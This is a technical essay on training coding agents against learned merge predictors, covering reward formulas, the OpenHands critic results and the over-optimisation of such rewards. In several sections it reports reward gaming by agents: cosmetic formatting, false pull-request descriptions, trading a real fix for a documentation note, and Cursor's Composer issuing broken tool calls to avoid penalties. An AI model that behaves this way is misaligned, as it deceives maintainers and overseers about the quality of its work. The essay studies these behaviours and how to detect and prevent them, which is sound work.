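Raising the merge probability from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the chance of rejection, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.55 lowers that chance by only a tenth. Log-odds reflect this difference and also make some errors harmless. In the earlier example with class weights, the correction multiplied the odds of every request by four, which adds 1.39 to every log-odds score. That constant disappears when the training algorithm subtracts the average score for the task.

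Log-odds have no upper limit, which is a drawback. Raising the merge probability from 0.990 to 0.999 earns three times the reward of raising it from 0.90 to 0.95, although it adds only nine merges per 1,000 patches. A developer would need thousands of test requests scored this high to know whether the difference is real.

A log-odds reward can also favour an agent that gets fewer patches merged. Suppose one agent's patches all have a merge probability of 0.70, while another's are split evenly between 0.999 and 0.01. Maintainers would merge 70% of the steady agent's patches and about 50% of the erratic agent's. But the average log-odds are 0.85 for the steady agent and 1.16 for the erratic one. Limiting all probabilities to the range from 0.05 to 0.95 before the conversion corrects the ranking in this example, because the erratic agent's average falls to zero. It also removes the incentive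 to raise scores above 0.95.

### Training on pairs

A developer can also train the reward model directly on pairs of patches, one preferred to the other. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the patch $y^+$ is preferred to $y^-$:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y^+)-r(y^-))}}$$

Training minimises the average of $-\ln P$ over all pairs. If the model scores the preferred patch 1.2 and the other 0.4, $P$ is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the scores are swapped, $P$ is 0.31 and the loss is 1.17, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly change it more.

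These scores are closely related to log-odds. Suppose two patches have merge probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, and maintainers decide on each independently. If they merge exactly one, the chance that it is the 0.95 patch is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.05} = 0.68$$

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same result for a score difference of 0.75, which is the gap in log-odds between the two patches.

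The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score for one task would not change the loss on that task's pairs. Scores from pairwise training can therefore rank patches for the same task, but they don't show whether the best one is good enough to keep. They are unsuitable for filtering across tasks unless the developer anchors them. *BoostAPR* (2026), a program-repair method whose reward model learns from test results, anchors its scores with an extra loss term that pulls each one towards a target value.

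### Where the pairs come from

Sometimes two people submit fixes for the same problem, such as the 29 February crash, and maintainers merge one of them. These pairs are most useful when both pull requests were open at the same time and a reviewer compared them. If a maintainer closed one as a duplicate of a fix already merged, the outcome may reflect only which arrived first.

Pairs from before and after review, like those in the Mathlib study, are easier to collect, since every merged request that changed during review provides at least one. The developer should keep only revisions that respond to a comment on the code, because a rebase can change the diff without improving it. Even then, the two versions usually take the same approach and differ in details. An agent's eight patches may take quite different approaches, and training only on revisions gives a model few examples of choosing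 between them. Rival requests are rarer but provide those examples.

A third source is ordinary commits, which Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* to train CodeFavor, a model that compares two pieces of code. They gave a language model the code before and after each of 22,469 Python commits. The language model explained each change and discarded those that were trivial or unclear. It rewrote the rest as pairs of code versions, each with an instruction for both versions and a criterion on which the later one was better. This produced 20,641 pairs. Another 41,595 came from having a larger model criticise and revise a small model's answers to programming tasks.

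CodeFavor takes both pieces of code together and outputs "A" or "B". Liu and colleagues trained it on every pair in both orders so that position wouldn't affect the output. They also removed comments from the revised answers, because a plausible comment can make faulty code look right.

The CodeFavor evaluation used 1,364 code pairs: 660 for correctness, 352 for efficiency, 207 for security and 145 for developers' own preferences. CodeFavor training improved the accuracy of the underlying models by up to 28.8%, and the resulting models matched others six to nine times their size. Human judgement was slower. Three developers spent a combined 23.4 minutes on each task and still left between 15% and 40% of tasks unsolved, depending on the category. The developers tended to be more accurate than the models on correctness but not on the other properties.

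For a merge-based reward, CodeFavor is mainly useful as a method for making pairs. Its labels assume that each commit improves the code. A commit can also add a feature or a hasty workaround, so the language model has to filter out such cases. The test pairs are short solutions to self-contained tasks, not patches to a large project, and none of the labels is a maintainer's decision on a pull request.

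A model that can only compare patches in pairs is also slower to use. Comparing every pair among eight candidates takes 28 evaluations, or 56 if the developer checks both orders, while a model that scores each patch separately takes eight.

### How normalisation magnifies small differences

Many developers train agents with GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. Like the scheme described at the start, it compares each patch's score with the average for its task, but the standard version also divides the difference by the standard deviation $s$ of the scores:

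$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

The result, called the advantage, determines how much more or less probable the algorithm makes each patch. Compare a group of nearly equal patches with one that contains large differences:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Similar patches:** score | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Score minus average | 0 | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Advantage ($s$ = 0.014) | 0 | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |
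| **Different patches:** score | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Score minus average | 0 | +0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Advantage ($s$ = 0.283) | 0 | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |

A lead of 0.02 has the same effect on the agent as a lead of 0.40. Switching to log-odds hardly helps, since the two largest advantages for the similar patches become +1.47 and −1.35. With only two patches per task, the division discards the size of the gap entirely, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, so the better patch always gets +1 and the other −1.

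This is a serious problem if small differences are mostly noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each score as the true quality plus a random error. If the standard deviation within a group is 0.01 for true quality and 0.03 for the error, the error accounts for 90% of the variance. Dividing by $s$ then scales this mostly random variation up to the same size as the variation in a group with real differences.

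Li and colleagues tested the effect by training an 8-billion-parameter chat model with a Bradley–Terry reward model. Leaving out the division raised the chat model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on one benchmark and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a creative-writing benchmark. The division made little difference on mathematics problems, where the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct.

Merge predictors are probably closer to the chat model's case. Much of their score depends on the project and the task, which all candidates share, so the scores within a group can be very close. The simplest remedy is to subtract the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation. A developer can also skip groups whose scores differ by less than the predictor's noise, and can estimate that noise by rescoring patches after a harmless change, such as renaming a local variable.

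*Pref-GRPO* (2025), a method for training image generators, replaces individual scores with pairwise preferences for the same reason. A version for patches should allow for near-ties. A preference model that must pick a winner in every comparison could give four almost identical patches win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which again exaggerates the differences.

### A critic trained on merges and code survival

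The closest direct test of a merge-based reward model is a study by Wang and colleagues, published in March 2026. It uses 38,241 conversations between users and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, which yielded 151,837 segments of work. Only 6% of the segments have a merge label, and 4% have a label for code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remain at the merge.

To learn from the rest, Wang and colleagues defined 24 "rubrics", most of them yes-or-no questions about a segment. Examples are whether the agent misunderstood the request, skipped reasonable tests or added features nobody wanted, and whether the user then asked to undo the work. OpenAI's o3 answered the questions from the conversation alone, without seeing whether the code was merged.

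The critic is a language model with 4 billion parameters. It reads up to 64,000 tokens of a segment, including the agent's commands and their output, and predicts the outcome and the answers to the rubrics. It takes about one second per segment, compared with 17 seconds for o3. The training data also included 4,238 runs from SWE-Gym, a collection of benchmark tasks, with test results as labels.

Wang and colleagues then had the critics choose among eight runs for each SWE-bench Verified task. Four runs used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four used Claude Opus 4.5. The choice matters only for the 148 tasks on which some runs passed the tests and others failed:

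| Training target | AUC on its own real-world label | Best-of-8 success |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | 0.48 (merge), 0.45 (survival) | 45.6% |
| Merge | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merge and rubrics | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Survival | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Survival and rubrics | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

Adding the rubrics made the merge-trained critic much better at choosing runs, although its AUC on real merges fell. Over all 500 tasks, the best critic raised the success rate from about 73% to 78%.

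Most of the improvement seems to come from the rubrics. But the comparison doesn't include a critic trained on rubrics without merge or survival labels, so it can't show whether those labels contributed anything. The test results from SWE-Gym may also have helped, since SWE-bench also measures success by test results.

OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026), which announced the critic, cites the AUCs of 0.69 and 0.58 as evidence that code survival is a better training signal than merging. However, each AUC measures how well a critic predicts its own label (on 1,083 test segments for survival and 1,547 for merges), so survival may simply be easier to predict. Without rubrics, the AUCs are almost equal, at 0.65 and 0.64.

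Wang and colleagues also tried three ways of using survival labels with the rubrics. The AUC of 0.69 is the best of the three results, and the other two were 0.54 and 0.51. On the shared test, best-of-8 selection, survival labels beat merge labels by 1.7 points with rubrics (two or three tasks) and by 6.5 points without them (about ten tasks). The larger gap is somewhat stronger evidence for survival, but the sample is still small.

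The critics predicted merges with an F1 of about 0.86, the same score they would get by always predicting a merge, since 75% of the test segments with merge labels were merged.

### Does the critic work within a single agent?

When a developer trains an agent, all the candidates for a task come from that agent. The results for each agent separately are therefore more relevant than those for the mixture. This table shows the gain over random choice in percentage points:

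| Training target | Four Sonnet runs | Four Opus runs | All eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Survival | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Survival and rubrics | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
| Survival as a fraction, and rubrics | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that rubrics help a critic work across different underlying models. The table supports this, since the critic with survival labels alone did worse than random on Opus. But even the best critic gained only 2.6 to 3.9 points within one agent, compared with 15.9 on the mixture. The gain on the mixture was already 14.8 points when the critic chose among four runs, so having more runs to choose from doesn't explain the difference.

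A likely explanation is that the critic partly recognises which model produced a run and gives higher scores to the one that succeeds more often. The last row of the table fits this, because that critic did slightly better than random within each agent but 12.3 points worse than random on the mixture, as would happen if it favoured the weaker agent. The stronger agent's runs may also contain visible signs of better work, which a critic should reward. A baseline that always picks a run by the stronger agent would help distinguish these explanations, but Wang and colleagues compare the critics only with random choice.

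There are no separate results for each agent for the critics trained on merge labels. Their 72.1% with rubrics could have the same cause.

### What success on tests leaves out

Because SWE-bench measures success only by tests, the experiment can't show the main benefit that merge labels are supposed to have. If a critic picks the more readable of two patches that both pass, its success rate doesn't change.

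A better test would have maintainers compare the critic's choice with a randomly chosen passing patch, without knowing which was which.

The critic trained only on benchmark runs predicts merges with an AUC of 0.48, no better than chance. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that passing tests differs from succeeding in real use. They may be right, but this critic is weak evidence because it was also worse than random at choosing among SWE-bench runs, so it hadn't learned to recognise test success very well either. Real conversations also involve several rounds of requests, while benchmark runs have only one.

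The rubrics provide more direct evidence. On SWE-bench, runs with an incomplete implementation had a success rate 21 points lower than other runs, but in real use their success rate was about one point higher. Several other faults were also associated with higher success in real use. Success rates were 6 points higher in runs that repeated a failed action and in runs that mishandled files, 5 points higher in runs that took risky actions without permission, and 4 points higher in runs that added unrequested features.

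These faults probably don't cause merges. Long, ambitious sessions give the agent more chances to make mistakes, and users may be more determined to merge the result. But a critic trained on merge outcomes could learn to reward unrequested features. A developer can test for this by adding an unneeded feature to a set of good patches and checking whether their scores rise.

### Stopping early and selecting training data

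Instead of always running an agent eight times, a developer can accept the first run that scores above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the critic trained on survival and rubrics accepted a run after 1.35 attempts on average, and the success rate was 17.7 points above random choice. Choosing at random among eight runs succeeds no more often than running the agent once, so the critic uses 35% more attempts than that baseline needs, though the 17.7-point gain would still justify them. Wang and colleagues report an 83% reduction in attempts because they compare the critic with eight runs.

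The size of the gain is hard to interpret, though, because the critic trained only on benchmark runs gained 12.9 points on the same measure, using 5.12 attempts, even though its best-of-8 choices were worse than random. A critic can reject obvious failures and still rank the best runs in the wrong order, so success at early stopping doesn't show that it ranks good patches well.

Wang and colleagues also used the critic to filter training data. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter coding model on equally large sets of segments chosen in three ways, then tested it on SWE-bench Verified:

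| Training data | Tasks solved out of 500 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 233 | 46.6% |
| Random segments | 231 | 46.2% |
| Segments with the highest critic scores | 239 | 47.8% |
| Segments whose code fully survived | 252 | 50.4% |

Choosing solutions with the critic solved six more tasks than the base model and eight more than choosing at random. Each rate has a margin of error of about 4 points. Comparing models on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but a gain of six tasks could easily be due to chance.

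Selecting by observed survival worked better, with a gain of 19 tasks over the base model. Developers who know a segment's outcome should therefore use it instead of a prediction. The critic is needed for segments without a known outcome, which make up 96% of this dataset, but the experiment gives little evidence that it selects well among them.

### Reinforcement learning

As of early December 2026, no published reinforcement learning run appears to use a merge predictor, also called a critic or acceptance model, as its reward. Companies don't publish all their training methods, so somebody may have tried this privately. Wang and colleagues mention reinforcement learning as a possible use of their critic but don't report trying it. *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) describes how, two months later, OpenHands used the critic to stop or retry weak runs before the agent pushed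 any code.

Reviews of the field also contain no example of a merge predictor used as a reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and sorts the rewards into five types: execution, similarity to a reference, retrieval, test coverage and learned preferences. A merge predictor would belong to the last type. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, studies rewards from tests, rubrics, user feedback and an agent that evaluates the finished code.

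Some similar-sounding work does not use merge probability to reward a coding model. Joshi and Kahani used reinforcement learning to train the predictor itself. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* converts 2 million pull requests into example edits for training a model, without scoring the model's output.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on what users do with its suggestions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues' *Improving Composer through real-time RL* reports that the company can release an improved version every five hours. In a comparative test on live users, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

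Checking whether edits remain is similar to measuring code survival, but Cursor rewards the user's observed response instead of a predicted one. This works because most users respond within an hour. Merge decisions can take days, and by then the agent may have changed several times. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on an older version's output makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. A merge predictor would avoid the wait, but its errors would become part of the reward.

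*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues at Xiaomi, 2026) describes the published training run with the most similar aim, which is to get agents to write code that is ready to merge. A language model ranks the patches that pass the tests. It reads the repository and the agent's steps, runs extra checks where needed, and considers whether each patch is precise, minimal and consistent with the rest of the code.

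The ranking gives each passing patch $i$ a factor $f_i$ between 0 and 1, which sets its share of the reward. With $\bar{R}$ as the share of patches that pass and $\bar{f}$ as the average factor among them, the advantage is

$$A_i = (1-\bar{R})\,\frac{f_i}{\bar{f}}$$

Suppose two of four patches pass and get factors of 1.0 and 0.6. Dong and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so without the ranking each passing patch would have an advantage of 0.5. With it, the two get 0.625 and 0.375, while the failed patches stay at −0.5. The total for passing patches is still 1. When Dong and colleagues lowered the weaker patches without restoring the total, the agent's runs quickly grew longer and its results became unstable.

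In their controlled comparison, the ranking improved pass rates later in training on one benchmark and reduced the number of steps on two. A merge predictor could supply the factors instead of the language model and would be much faster. Xiaomi's grader takes about 600 seconds for a group of runs, while OpenHands' critic would need about 18 seconds to score 16 segments one after another. But the grader can run the code to check a suspected fault, and the critic has only the record of the run.

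## What happens when an agent is optimised against the predictor

A merge predictor learns which features correlated with merges in patches that were not written to raise its score. When a developer trains an agent on that score, the agent's patches change in ways that raise it, and the features that are easiest to change tend to change first. Over-optimisation begins when the score keeps rising but the quality of the patches stops improving or starts to fall.

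### Features that are cheap to change

An agent can easily rewrite a description, and description length is among the most important inputs to some predictors. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared the pull request descriptions of five agents. OpenAI Codex was the only one that often used headings and lists, and it also had the highest merge rate. A predictor trained on these requests could also learn to reward headings. But the median time to a decision on a Codex request was 0.02 hours, or about 72 seconds, so the layout can hardly have persuaded many reviewers. Qi and colleagues looked at 111 performance fixes by GitHub Copilot that people had merged or rejected without writing anything. The merged and rejected fixes had similar description lengths, headings and patch sizes.

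Smaller patches are also more likely to be merged. In Ehsani and colleagues' data, ranking agents' pull requests from fewest to most changed lines would predict merging with an AUC of about 0.59. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) still finds the relationship after adjusting for the agent and for reviewers' engagement. An agent rewarded for small patches might leave out the test when it fixes the 29 February crash.

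Easier tasks also have higher merge rates. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 82.1% for documentation, 66.1% for new features and 55.4% for performance work. At those rates, an agent that raised its share of documentation tasks from 30% to 70%, with new features making up the rest, would raise its merge rate from 71% to 77% without writing better code. Developers usually choose the training tasks, but an agent can still do an easier version of one. If asked to fix a date parser that fails on 29 February, it could instead add a note to the documentation that the date is unsupported. The predictor could then score the note above a real fix, even if patches are compared only with others for the same task.

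Rewarding house style could teach an agent useful conventions or only the vocabulary that goes with them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports that a prompt change raised a model's agreement with reference explanations of code defects from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the wording of the explanations and was no more precise at identifying defects.

Comments in the code can have a similar effect when a language model scores it. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) added the comment "correct code" to solutions of programming problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then accepted 35% of the wrong Python solutions, up from 19%. Unused functions and long random variable names also changed the verdicts of the models they tested. Those models date from 2024, so a developer should repeat the test on the model used in the predictor.

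Finally, an agent could learn to avoid files that attract discussion. If the leap-year bug is in a calendar module that many people care about, the agent might work around it in the parser and leave the module's other callers broken.

### Adaptation and gaming

Some of these changes are harmless adaptation, because maintainers want clear descriptions and focused patches. A change is gaming when it raises the agent's score without making the patch more useful to maintainers. Splitting a 400-line patch into two can be either. The split helps if each half works and makes sense by itself, but not if the first half depends on code that the agent never submits.

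To test whether a suspected change improves patches or only raises their score, a developer can undo it in a sample of patches and show maintainers both versions without saying which is which. If undoing the change lowers the score but the maintainers have no preference, the predictor is rewarding a cosmetic change.

False descriptions are a clear way for an agent to game the predictor. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found serious mismatches between description and code in 406 of 23,247 pull requests. Most commonly, the description included changes that the agent hadn't made. Maintainers merged 28.3% of the mismatched requests and 80.0% of the others, so they often notice the mismatch or reject the request for related reasons. A predictor that reads only the description can't detect the mismatch. One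 that also reads the diff has few examples to learn from, because only 1.7% of the requests had this problem.

### Selecting with a weak score

Suppose that score and quality are jointly normal, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is 0.2. The highest of eight independent scores is 1.42 on average. A patch with score $s$ has an expected quality of $0.2s$, so best-of-8 selection raises expected quality by

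$$0.2 \times 1.42 = 0.28$$

standard deviations. A perfect scorer would raise it by 1.42. The weak score therefore achieves a fifth of the possible gain, which may still be worth having. More candidates would help too, with a gain of 0.50 for best-of-100.

Now add a cosmetic feature, such as the amount of formatting in the description. It is unrelated to quality, has a standard deviation of $v$ across the candidates, and adds directly to the score. The correlation between the new score and quality is $0.2/\sqrt{1+v^2}$, and the gain shrinks in proportion. The last column assumes that each unit of formatting also lowers quality by 0.05, for example because it hides information the reviewer needs:

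| Spread of the cosmetic feature, $v$ | Correlation with quality | Gain if the feature is harmless | Gain if it lowers quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.68 |

As the spread grows without limit, the gain from a harmless feature approaches zero, and even a slightly harmful feature eventually makes selection worse than picking a patch at random.

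Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because the agent isn't limited to chance variation between eight patches. One more unit of formatting raises the score by 1, while improving code quality by a standard deviation raises it by only 0.2 on average. Training will therefore mostly increase formatting for as long as the score rewards it.

### Measuring over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure this effect carefully. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. They had it compare pairs of chatbot answers and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on its choices. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for its answers.

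They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which shows how far the model's output has drifted from that of the starting model. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of

$$\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_0(y)$ are the probabilities that the new and the starting model give to answer $y$. For best-of-n selection it is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.2 when $n$ is 8. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

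$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-8 raises the gold score by 0.80. The gain peaks at 1.0 with about 150 candidates and falls to 0.66 with 60,000, the largest number Gao and colleagues tried. The proxy's own score keeps rising over this whole range.

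Larger proxy reward models and more training data reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method can't be carried over to the other.

Random errors in the score, like those in the normal example without formatting, can slow the gain but can't make it reverse. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example of how a rare output can cause it. A model produces good answers 49% of the time, mediocre ones 49% of the time and bad ones 2% of the time, with acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model ranks good above mediocre, so it looks sound on ordinary output, but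 it gives the rare bad answer the highest score of all. Best-of-n selection would then have these results:

| Candidates | Chance that a bad answer is among them | Average acceptability of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 8 | 15% | 0.82 |
| 32 | 48% | 0.66 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

Gao and colleagues treated the gold model's choices as correct by definition in their experiments. They point out that this setup leaves out the possibility that real labels differ from what people want. Merge labels certainly do differ, so the limits for a merge predictor are probably tighter.

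Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers. The best achievable gain grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence. The safe amount of drift therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, and ten times as many comparisons add just 2.3 to it. The pattern held when noise flipped a third of the labels. But that noise was random, whereas errors in merge labels depend on things like patch size, and more data of the same kind doesn't average those out.

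### Recent evidence, including on code

Selecting among a few patches seems fairly safe. *SWE-World* (2026) tested three learned scorers at choosing among up to eight runs per task from one coding agent, which solved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with a single run. One scorer raised this steadily to 68.2%. Another stopped improving at about five runs and reached 59.4%. The third fluctuated from three runs on and ended at 59.6%. None did worse than a single run, though success again meant only passing tests.

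Longer optimisation is riskier. *SpecBench* (2026) reports on agents that repeatedly revised a program to raise a public score, with a private evaluation held back. The public score often rose without real gains, and the gap widened with the number of steps. Having the agent reflect on its work helped only in some conditions.

The damage can also come early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence was still below 0.01. By the end of training, accuracy on a set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the answers were longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

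Such a collapse isn't inevitable. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) found reward hacking (gaming the reward) on some datasets but not others. The outcome depends on whether the scorer's errors favour outputs that the agent can easily produce.

### Products trained on user acceptance

Code editors provide evidence closer to merging, since their users regularly accept or reject suggested code. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) directly tested an acceptance predictor as a reward. They trained it on 168,807 Copilot suggestions shown to 535 programmers, and the version used in this test had an AUC of 0.70. They took correct solutions to 164 Python problems and, for each solution, made a fragment ending at each token. They used the predictor to choose among these fragments, given the task description and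 the first one to three lines.

The complete solution would have been the most useful suggestion, but for more than 60 of the problems the predictor chose a fragment from the first fifth of the solution, and for at least 40 it chose a single token. This makes sense as a forecast, because the first line of a suggestion is more likely to be right than all of it. A merge predictor could favour incomplete patches for the same reason. The size of the effect could differ elsewhere, since this predictor was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short themselves.

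GitHub met a similar problem with Copilot. *The road to better completions* explains that the company first tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub then added other targets, including the number of characters that users accept and keep. An early version trained with reinforcement learning instead produced long completions with too many comments, so GitHub began to penalise unnecessary comments.

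Cursor trained its Tab model, which suggests edits as people type, to withhold suggestions that users would probably reject. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for none. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

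so the model should make a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before. They had fewer bad ones to dismiss, which is a real benefit, but the acceptance rate alone would suggest a much more capable model.

Cursor's Composer agent learned undesirable ways to avoid penalties. Jackson and colleagues report that they originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls (a tool call is a command to do something such as read a file or run a program). Composer began to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts then earned no negative reward. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was penalised only for code it had written. The share of responses with an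 edit would have dropped sharply if the team hadn't noticed the change through monitoring. The team fixed both problems by changing the reward, and in the first case it counted broken calls as failures.

Merge decisions arrive much later than these user responses, so the developer of a merge predictor might not notice such a problem until the run is over.

### When agents write the next training set

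Retraining the predictor on recent merges can fail to stop the agent exploiting it, because the agent's own requests change that data. Suppose 200 of 1,000 human requests include a checklist, and maintainers merge 90% of those and 70% of the rest. An agent trained on the resulting predictor then adds a checklist to all 1,000 of its requests, and maintainers merge 600 of them. The merge rate for all requests with a checklist is now (180 + 600)/1,200, or 65%, which is below the 70% for requests without one. A predictor retrained on everything would penalise checklists, including those of careful human contributors. Further training would then lead the agent to drop the checklist and use some other feature that raises its score.

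Agents already write enough pull requests for this to matter. The AIDev dataset alone contains 932,791 of them from 116,211 repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026). Maintainers may also change how they review as they learn what agents' code is like. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code. If maintainers become stricter, a predictor trained on last year's merges will overestimate the chance of a merge. New merge decisions will also be less useful as training labels if maintainers stop reading the code closely.

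Reviewers are increasingly AI systems too. In repositories with both human and agent pull requests, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71% of agents' pull requests received a review, but 58% of those were reviewed only by agents. About 70% of agents' pull requests therefore had no visible human review, and the figure for human-written ones was almost the same. If a comment in a bad patch misleads both the predictor and an AI reviewer, the patch may be merged and then labelled a good example in the next training set. Developers should record who reviewed each pull request and keep a set of human judgements that doesn't depend on new merges.

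### Safeguards and their costs

The most common safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The developer subtracts $\lambda \ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ from the reward for each patch, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps the agent closer to its original behaviour. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. The penalty also limits real improvements. Keeping the drift small does not guarantee safety, since the legal model lost accuracy at a KL divergence below 0.01.

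Another option is to train several predictors and use their average or lowest score. If three predictors score a patch 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, using the lowest score limits how much the agent can gain from a flaw in the other two. However, the developer has to run every predictor on every patch, and some good patches will get low scores. Predictors trained on the same merges will also share errors, such as scoring small changes too highly, so it helps to include one trained on different labels.

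A developer can also remove features that the agent could easily exploit, for example by deleting comments and giving every patch the same description before scoring, but the agent then learns nothing about writing good descriptions. Correcting for one feature may also not be enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model, and found that correcting for length did not eliminate over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

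Collecting new labels on the agent's own patches addresses the cause more directly, because it trains the predictor on the outputs it now has to score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds with small chat models, using a gold reward model instead of people to supply the labels. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest. Restarting the agent from the original model each round was reliable but discarded what it had learned, while continuing from the latest version often failed to correct early over-optimisation.

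If merges are the measure, somebody has to review the patches in each round. Sending experimental patches to open-source projects would use up volunteers' time, so the developer should pay reviewers instead.

The most informative safeguard is a panel of maintainers whose judgements never enter the training data. At each check, they compare a patch by the current agent with one by the starting agent for the same task, without knowing which is which. With 100 tasks, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. If each comparison takes 20 minutes, one check takes about 33 hours of work. The developer should avoid using the panel to choose among dozens of versions, because the winner would be chosen partly for happening to suit those 100 tasks.

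### When to stop a run

The two curves that developers usually watch during training are the reward and the KL divergence. As *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out, neither reveals that quality has started to fall. These readings are more useful:

| Reading | Stop the run when |
|---|---|
| Panel's preference for the current agent over the starting agent | It falls by more than the margin of error while the score rises |
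| Predictor's within-task AUC on the agent's latest patches, judged by the panel | It is no longer clearly above 0.5 |
| Pass rate on hidden tests | It falls clearly below that of the starting agent |
| Patch size, description length and number of comments | One of them moves sharply and the panel sees no improvement |
| Share of tasks with no code edit, or only a documentation edit | It rises sharply |
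| Disagreement between predictors | It grows well beyond its level at the start |

The last three take so little compute that they can be calculated at every step, and a sharp change in any of them is a reason to call the panel early. In the legal study, the correlation between the reward and the correct answers stayed near zero through most of the training, which would have justified stopping almost immediately.

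*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends fixing the statistic, the sampling plan and the calculation of uncertainty before looking at a new version. Otherwise, a good score makes it tempting to explain away a bad reading. The tasks can stay the same from check to check, but the patches must be new, because a predictor that the developer hasn't retrained gives old patches the same scores however badly it misjudges the agent's latest work.

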